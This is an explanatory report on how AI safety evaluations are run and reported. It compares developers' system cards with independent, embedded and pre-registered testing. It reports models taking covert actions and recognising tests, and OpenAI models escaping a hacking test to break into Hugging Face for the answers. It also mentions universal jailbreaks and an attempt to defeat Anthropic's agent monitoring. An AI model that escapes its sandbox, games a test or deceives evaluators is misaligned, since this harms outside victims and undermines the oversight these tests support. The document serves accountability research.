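# Independent and pre-registered AI safety evaluations compared with developers' own reports

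## Safety evaluations and the decision to release a model

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, behaves harmfully, or has safeguards that withstand attempts to bypass them. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests on their own models. They describe the tests in a developer's report, which may be a system card (covering one model) or a risk report (covering the whole company). They also rely on the tests when making the release decision, which is whether to make a model available to the public or for wide use inside the company. The same company therefore builds the model, tests it, reports on the tests and decides whether it is safe enough to release.

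Independent evaluation and pre-registration are two well-known ways to make evidence from safety evaluations more trustworthy. In an independent evaluation, a body outside the developer's control designs and runs the tests. Pre-registration, a practice familiar from clinical trials, means making a dated record before testing of what the testers will test, how they will score it and what result would change their conclusion. Neither method lets an evaluation certify that a system is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the science is too young for independent tests to give confident assurances of safety. The tests provide evidence of varying strength, and the dispute is over how much that strength depends on who did the testing and when they settled the method.

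### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when the testers try hard to make it perform. In one common format, testers hide a short piece of text, the "flag", in a computer system and ask the model to find it. UK AISI uses this format extensively. One advantage is that scoring is automatic, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. A model that finds few flags may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools. UK AISI's staff also found that scores vary greatly between branches of cyber work, so testers can infer little about the other branches from a weak result in one.

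A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it could do. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, built simulated tasks and counted "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that extra training against such behaviour reduced the rate for its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI added that the figures may partly reflect models getting better at recognising a test.

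A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model stop someone who means harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the CAISI team found two security flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team found an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped a little earlier, it might well have reported that the safeguards held.

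Testers use different settings for tests with different purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* measured behaviour, such as the handling of disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there. It measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find their upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but the behaviour scores are weak evidence of how the model acts when it reasons at length.

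### One model from training to release

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convenient case because the company later described the outside testing in some detail. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive stages. OpenAI's staff test the model under the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines which levels of ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity call for stronger safeguards.

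*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, describes two internal stages as typical. Company teams first assess whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that can't help plan an attack needs little protection against requests to do so, so a report can base its safety claim on capability tests alone. Once a model can help, the claim has to rest on the safeguards and the model's behaviour. There is no formula for the final judgment, which depends on factors such as where and how the company will deploy the model.

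External groups began testing GPT-5 before it was final. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they received early checkpoints, a selection of the company's own results and, for groups testing biology and cybersecurity, versions with and without safety mitigations. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. METR, a nonprofit, applied its own measure of how well models carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI also invited a panel of specialists to try biology scenarios they had devised and score how much the model would help a novice.

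Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model, because later training may change them. OpenAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave assessors the final launch candidates for o3 as well as early checkpoints. Time is also a constraint. UK AISI estimates that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that a deep round with experts and human volunteers takes several weeks. It uses the light round to decide whether the deep one is necessary, but its staff acknowledge that they don't yet know how often a light test misses something a deep one would find.

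OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card at launch, and METR dates its own report on the model the same day, 7 August 2025. Readers could therefore compare the two only after OpenAI had decided to release the model. OpenAI describes the outside results as one input to that decision. Its agreements with the American and British government testers were voluntary, and the choice to release remained the company's. There is reason to continue testing after release, because a new tool, a model update or better prompting can give a model abilities that nobody measured before launch.

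### Four questions about any test

The term "third-party evaluation" tends to blur four questions: who ran the test, who designed it, who may publish the result, and whether anyone fixed the plan in advance. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by retraining it. The company ran the experiments itself, saying that few outside groups have the infrastructure, and asked outside assessors to criticise the method over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response and explained why it rejected the other recommendations. This was external review, in which an outsider judges the developer's evidence and reasoning with few or no new tests. In a replication, an outside team repeats the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring. That can expose a coding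 error or a fluke, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, but the repeat will miss any danger that the original test missed.

Designing an evaluation also includes choosing what to test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow. An assessor that keeps to such a list may use excellent methods of its own and still never examine the areas the developer would prefer to leave untested. UK AISI considers the freedom to choose which risks to evaluate part of what makes an outside test legitimate.

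The contract language that OpenAI made public in 2025 requires assessors to get written approval before publishing and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under those terms, an evaluator could design and run a test on its own and still have no right to disclose the results. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published after such a review.

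An independent evaluator does not necessarily commit to a plan before testing. UK AISI, which is about as independent of developers as any tester, said it was still working towards defining in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. A developer can also commit to a plan without involving an outsider. A published safety policy is a partial plan because it names thresholds before the model exists, though it may not specify the tests, settings or scoring.

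Independence guards against testers who gain from a favourable result, but even an independent tester can make choices after seeing the results, which pre-registration guards against. The table shows which of these risks remain under each combination of the two safeguards.

| | Plan fixed before testing | Plan open until the results are in |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's own test** | The company can't quietly move the pass mark or drop a bad result. It may still have chosen an easy test. | The company can choose an easy test and then choose what to report. Readers depend on its good faith. |
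| **Independent test** | The tester has less reason to favour the company and less room to adjust afterwards. Too little access or time can still spoil the result. | The tester has less reason to favour the company, but can still pick among settings and results after seeing them. |

Suppose a company records in advance that its model will pass if it solves fewer than 10 of 50 hacking tasks, and the model solves 14. If the record is public, readers can see whether the company later drops five of the solved tasks or raises the limit to 15. But the record doesn't show that the tasks resemble a real attack, and a company that wanted a pass could have picked tasks that don't. An outside group has no stake in a pass, so it will probably choose tasks that test the model more thoroughly, but without a pre-registered plan it may try ten different settings and report only the most alarming result.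 Deciding what to publish after seeing the results can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Neither pre-registration nor independence deals with a model that can detect when it is being tested and changes its behavior.

### From the GPT-4 tests to evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities began on a small scale. In early 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which later became METR, tested GPT-4 and a version of Anthropic's Claude before release. According to a statement from the time, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a reliable judgment of GPT-4 as launched would have required experiments on the final version and fine-tuning (extra training) by ARC itself. ARC had done neither. METR later described its early work with the companies as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or commitments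 on access.

For a while, it looked as if developers might stop giving outside evaluators access to their models. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and that other evaluators had little. METR's own dated list of evaluation reports partly supports this, with no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. Meanwhile, the British institute started building its testing team in November 2023, and in the summer of 2024 OpenAI promised the institute's American counterpart early access to OpenAI's next model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported. Entries on METR's list became more frequent from August 2024, and there were 15 by September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three, all on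 Chinese models, involved no company.

In 2026, outsiders also began to study the companies that develop the models. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and in May METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several of its models in a closed test environment, and had weakened some of their usual refusals for the test. The models got out of the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.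 OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had also noticed the activity, but the public first heard of the break-in from the victim rather than from the developer whose testing had failed. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, on which METR had published a pre-release evaluation less than a month before. Another was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so outside tests tied to a public launch would not have covered it. Other AI executives soon demanded a fuller account, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported, and OpenAI engaged METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour.

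The incident strengthened the case for letting outsiders see what happens inside a company well before any launch. It was a weaker argument for having outsiders run the tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had also found model activity that went beyond the intended boundaries of their evaluations.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with this kind of access. Such embedded evaluators come from an outside body but work within a developer's offices and systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team has six members and noted experts' concern that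 the companies choose their own reviewers.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

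Some researchers thought this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to the assessors' narrow scopes. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

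## How a developer's choices shape its own evaluation results

To measure a risk, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid, a company's staff must decide which threat to test, which tasks to use, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, how many attempts to allow, how to score the answers, where to set the pass mark, what to conclude and what to publish. Most of these decisions have several reasonable options. A company can therefore reach a reassuring result without falsifying anything by repeatedly picking the reasonable option that suits it, and its staff may not notice they are doing this.

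### Choosing the threat, the tasks and the model version

No company can test for every harm, so it makes sense to focus on a few severe ones, such as help with biological weapons. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider measuring marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. A company that wanted a good result would leave out a threat that its model handles badly, or assume that search engines already help attackers a great deal. Readers can question that assumption if the company states it, but a missing threat is harder to notice because they have to compare the report with the company's safety policy or a competitor's report.

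The tasks are stand-ins, since nobody can test a model by asking it to build a real weapon. Developers have good reasons to keep the tasks private, because published questions may contain dangerous information and the answers may end up in later models' training data. But privacy also makes a badly chosen test harder to spot. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" but gave no examples. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) pointed out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. One example with the sensitive parts removed would have helped readers judge this.

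Testing an early version of a model leaves time to fix problems, but a company with a stake in the result would be tempted to test whichever version does best and let readers assume that the result applies to the one it releases. Readers can check for an exact version name and a list of the safeguards that were active. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own simulated attacks confirmed the fix, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so readers had only OpenAI's account of the version released to the public.

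### Why weak effort makes a model look safer

A developer's incentive to elicit a model's full ability depends on the kind of test. On a mathematics or coding benchmark, a high score helps sell the product, so the company gives the model good tools and plenty of computing time. On a dangerous-capability test, a high score can mean a delayed launch and expensive safeguards. If the testers write a poor prompt or cut the computing time, the score falls and the model looks safer. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and it can result from rushed work as well as dishonesty.

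In the earlier example, the company's model passes if it solves fewer than 10 of 50 hacking tasks. The model solves 14 with good tools and fails, but it might solve only 6 with a bare prompt, and the company could then truthfully report a pass.

Differences of this size are realistic. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses (sets of tools for the model to use). Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). The gap was even larger in CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests for which Meta made no real effort to draw out the models' full abilities. Google's Project Naptime applied basic techniques to do so and raised the score on one class of those tests from 5% to 100%. Meta acknowledged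 the result in the next edition but still made no such effort.

Testers can also mistake a refusal for inability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined two early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its separate filter for biological content, but the model itself still declined many tasks. It wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at a task that involved getting DNA fragments past suppliers' safety screening. On a series of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio had difficulty drawing conclusions from the remaining answers. Someone who found a way around the refusals might get far more help than the raw scores suggest. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version they have trained to comply with every request.

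A developer can have honest reasons to limit its elicitation effort, since elicitation is expensive and no budget will reveal everything a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* allows for tests that assume an attacker with limited data and computing power. Similarly, a 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked for reliable upper bounds on what models can do within the available budget. Readers can judge the effort only if the developer describes the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and how often the model refused.

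The number of attempts a developer allows also affects the result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again, but a novice following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks before discovering the mistake. A company that wanted its model to look both capable and safe would report the best of many attempts on a coding benchmark and a single attempt on a hacking test. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including multiple attempts, though it believed the effect was small.

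Developers don't always gain from a low score, because a company can also advertise a model by stressing how dangerous it is. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of doing this with Mythos, a powerful model with restricted access. Transformer quoted him as calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to tell people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter. So the pressure towards weak elicitation is probably strongest where a high score would block a release or require expensive safeguards, and weaker where the ability is a selling point.

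### Scoring, pass marks and conclusions

In OpenAI's 2025 report on o3, the model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with failed laboratory procedures, so the new model looked no more dangerous. OpenAI had used a format with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran it in a harder format that requires the model to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hidden the difference because both models had reached its ceiling. OpenAI's choice of format has an innocent explanation, since SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also stated which format it used, and without that detail outsiders would have had trouble explaining the discrepancy.

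Testers also have to decide whether a refusal counts as zero or is excluded, and this choice can reverse a ranking. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Neither method is obviously right, because counting refusals as zero mixes up skill and willingness, while excluding them may leave an unrepresentative set of questions.

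A cautious company sets its pass mark well below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for abilities that its testers failed to draw out. It may later have a good reason to move the mark, for example if the test turns out to measure textbook knowledge, but readers can detect the change only if an earlier document states the original mark. A company may also accept a low score as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but dismiss a high score as an early warning that proves nothing about real attacks. Open Philanthropy asked for tests hard enough that a strong score would be compelling evidence of an ability to cause serious harm, which would make high scores harder to dismiss.

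The choice of comparison also affects the conclusion. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, and the new model scored somewhat higher. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model did better than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which makes the model look somewhat better by comparison. Even so, most readers would judge the risk differently if they were told that the model was about as good as an expert rather than somewhat better than Google's previous model.

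A developer's choice of what to publish often leaves no trace. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness, which a company may press to leave out of a summary because nobody came to harm. Journalists could follow OpenAI's changes to its scores for the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because the Internet Archive had saved successive copies of the announcement. Forlini found that Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 5.5% to 11.5% on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that it doesn't sell. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI said that it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates. The episode shows that a developer can report several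 defensible figures for the same model within a day, but it is poor evidence of bad faith.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Researchers have measured selective reporting, or choosing what to publish after seeing the results, on Chatbot Arena. On this public leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the organisers let a few companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred. In the first three months of 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

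Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because every score is partly luck, and the top score probably belongs to a version that was lucky as well as good. On average, the highest score will be greater than one picked in advance. For example, if ten versions are equally good and luck makes their scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

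Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where several of them worked, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how much it raises scores. The simulations also leave the size of the gain unclear, because the paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Cohere also competes on the leaderboard, and the researchers disclose that the study began because Cohere staff suspected the site was treating their models unfairly.

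Some of the gain from testing many versions may be real, because if the versions differ in quality, the top scorer is more likely to be a good one, and the company can release it. That defence fails if the company releases a different version from the one that earned the score. Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by using an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

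### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which rival models solved about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the gap in its notes on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI might have used better tools or more computing time, and it might have run an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version, said the released o3 was a different model and used less computing power at every setting, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the foundation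 found a similar drop on its own reasoning tests. OpenAI had disclosed some of this itself. Its research chief, Mark Chen, mentioned "aggressive" computing settings when he announced the 25%, and the results it published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

A less innocent explanation is that OpenAI had seen the problems. Epoch disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50. This access gave OpenAI the opportunity to train on the answers, but isn't evidence that it did.

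Epoch's 10% wasn't definitive either, since an independent tester, like a developer, can fail to bring out a model's full ability or use a faulty test. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit on how much text models could read and write tenfold, because they kept reaching it. In June 2026 it dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page.

Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath both measure general ability, and the companies wanted high scores. Both cases show how much a result can change even when everyone involved can defend what they did, though neither shows a company concealing a danger. If FrontierMath had been a test of weapons design, the company would have preferred the 10% figure, and a company with 27 versions or 27 sets of prompts could have published the lowest score. A result picked this way deserves less weight than the same result from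 a single planned run. The problem is smaller when a model scores close to zero under every setting, because the scores then barely differ.

Safety results are also harder to check than benchmark scores. Epoch could test o3 because OpenAI had released it, and anyone could compare Epoch's score with OpenAI's. Few outsiders can obtain a model without its safeguards, and many of the safety tests are private. A misleadingly low score on a dangerous-capability test could therefore go undetected much longer than a misleadingly high score in mathematics.

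### From months of testing to days

Good elicitation takes time, so a short testing period is likely to make a model look less capable than it is. According to an April 2025 Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 went through six months of safety testing, but testers had only days for o3. People involved said testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had also promised to test models after giving them extra training on dangerous biology, but had apparently done so only with older, weaker models. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. The evidence is mostly testimony from insiders, and OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable, but automation doesn't do much to speed up the work of laboratory experts or the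 preparation of data for extra training.

The 2026 figures are better documented, though they concern outside testers. According to SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. OpenAI's own staff may have had Astra for much longer.

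Developers can recover some testing time by releasing a model in stages. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had released it to a limited group (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more demanding approach. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The hash would also stop a company from testing one version and using another. A fixed wait wouldn't guarantee careful testing, but finishing the tests early would no longer let a developer use the model sooner.

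### What system cards leave out

Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a list of 23 details that readers need to judge chemical and biological tests. They chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed any company had published by spring 2025. At least one report gave at least partial information on 16 of the 23 items, but no single test was documented nearly as fully. The Gemini report covered 5 of the 19 applicable items for its best-documented test, and the o3 report covered 11 of 20 for its best.

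None of the three reports fully described how testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and none stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing, or how easily the model could have failed the evaluation.

Reporting was still patchy in 2026. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card for GPT-6 Astra didn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a drop from 4.2% to 2% might be due to chance. On 100 questions, that drop would be about two answers.

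Fuller reports would help, but a company can fully document a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for tracking how completely companies document their tests, warns that companies may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

### What internal teams do better

The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside tests complement a company's own but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems and development processes in depth. The forum represents the companies and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is good. An internal tester can use every checkpoint, remove the safeguards and ask the person who trained the model why it behaves strangely. OpenAI says few outside groups could have run its gpt-oss experiments.

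Internal teams can also test throughout training. If they run the same tests on each checkpoint, they can see when an ability appears and investigate the cause, while an outsider who arrives a week before launch sees only the result. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides on release. A company that discovers a weakness early can retrain the model, but if it learns of the weakness days before launch, it may have time only to add a filter.

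OpenAI published an unfavourable result about its own model when it reported that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had explained before the release that a model can reach this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After its staff reached this conclusion, the company strengthened its protections against harmful hacking, isolated the model more strictly inside the company, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. An admission like this is more convincing than a reassurance from the same company, which has less reason to invent bad results than good ones. This admission is less convincing than it could be, though, because hacking ability has commercial value and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which would have made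 a low rating hard to defend.

A team that keeps fixing a model until it passes the same tests may end up with one that handles those tests well but fails on slightly different ones. The team therefore needs some tests that it hasn't used during development, and an outside group can supply them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even a replication may show that small changes in the prompt shift the score.

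## How much a favourable result should count

A passed test is reassuring only to the extent that an unsafe model would probably have failed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. Its odds form uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe:

odds of safe after the result = odds of safe before × likelihood ratio

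Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, so the odds are 9 to 1 that a given model is safe. A safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. A pass raises the odds to 40.5 to 1, and the risk that the model is unsafe falls from 10% to about 2.4%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one eighth, and raises the risk to about 47%.

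Nobody knows these probabilities for a real safety test. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective and because the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Invented numbers can't establish how risky a real model is, but they show which features of a test matter and roughly how much.

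### Reporting the best of five

If the company instead runs five independent variants of the test and reports a pass when the model passes any of them, a safe model is almost certain to get a reported pass. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it gets a reported pass about 67% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.5, and the risk that the model is unsafe after a reported pass is about 7% rather than 2.4%.

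If the company published all five results, readers would learn far more than they would from one test. Five passes would mean the model was almost certainly safe, while one pass and four failures would mean it was about 99% likely to be unsafe. If the company says only that the model passed, either could have happened.

The figures depend on the variants being independent, meaning that a lucky result on one doesn't change the chance of a lucky result on another. If the five variants nearly always agree, the company gains little by picking the best, but five passes are then little more evidence than one.

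Readers often can't tell how many tests a company ran. If they think a reported pass is equally likely to have come from one planned test or from the best of five, the ratio is about 2.2 and the risk is just under 5%. A company that ran only one test therefore gets less credit than it deserves, and has a reason to want proof that it ran only one.

### Bad news from the developer

Selection weakens a reported pass, because the company may have searched for it, but strengthens a reported failure. If the company would have announced any pass it could find, an announced failure means that the model failed all five variants. That happens to one safe model in 100,000 and to about one unsafe model in three. Real tests share flaws, so the actual ratio would be less extreme, but selection would still make a reported failure stronger evidence. Readers therefore seldom have to discount bad news for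 selection, as they have to with good news.

The argument is weaker when the bad news has commercial value or would be hard to hide, as with OpenAI's high rating of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. A company might also admit to a small problem to make the rest of its report look frank. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman whose customer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. By the same reasoning, if a company highlights ten results and the weakest is mediocre, readers should suspect that the results it left out are mediocre or worse.

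Failures can also count for more because they are stronger evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it. A long run of clean results is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the sample might have missed a rare behaviour.

### When a clean result says little

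An outside tester has less reason to look for a favourable result, but its test isn't necessarily harder to pass. Suppose an outside group with a few days and limited access would clear a safe model 95% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time. A clean result is then only about 1.2 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. It lowers the risk that the model is unsafe from 10% to 8.6%, which is less reassurance than the developer's best of five provided. Finding a problem would raise the risk to about 31%, so a hurried outside test is useful mainly because it might find one.

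How much a favourable result should count depends on how much the procedure's results differ between safe and unsafe models. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A second kind of campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, and five failed campaigns of this kind raise the odds less than one failed campaign of the first kind. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the model's last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred trials.

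Testers can estimate how often their procedure catches an unsafe model by trying it on a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test hides its abilities and the reference model doesn't.

A test with no harmful responses is weaker evidence that a model is acceptable when the harm is rarer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If an unacceptable model responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, a result with no harmful responses multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. Exactly one harmful response would then divide the odds by about 1.5, outweighing a clean result.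 At the higher rates, one harmful response would still favour the model, because an unacceptable model would be expected to produce about five.

### What silence means

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a merchant who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. The merchant therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers treat whatever he withholds as bad news, so he discloses everything.

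If this held for AI, nobody would need to force developers to publish their safety results. A company with good results would publish them, a company with middling results would publish to avoid looking worse, and readers could assume that a company that published nothing had bad results.

The argument holds only if buyers can check the seller's statements, disclosure costs nothing, the seller knows the quality of the product, and buyers reason correctly. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to detect when the seller is withholding something. He suggested that others study the case where nobody can verify how much data the seller has.

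Outsiders rarely know how many tests an AI company ran, and they can't repeat the ones it keeps private. The company may have a good reason for silence, such as when the details of a biology test would help an attacker. It may also not know what its model can do, if its staff made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, when sellers' tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with a bad result stays silent and is mistaken for one with no clear result.

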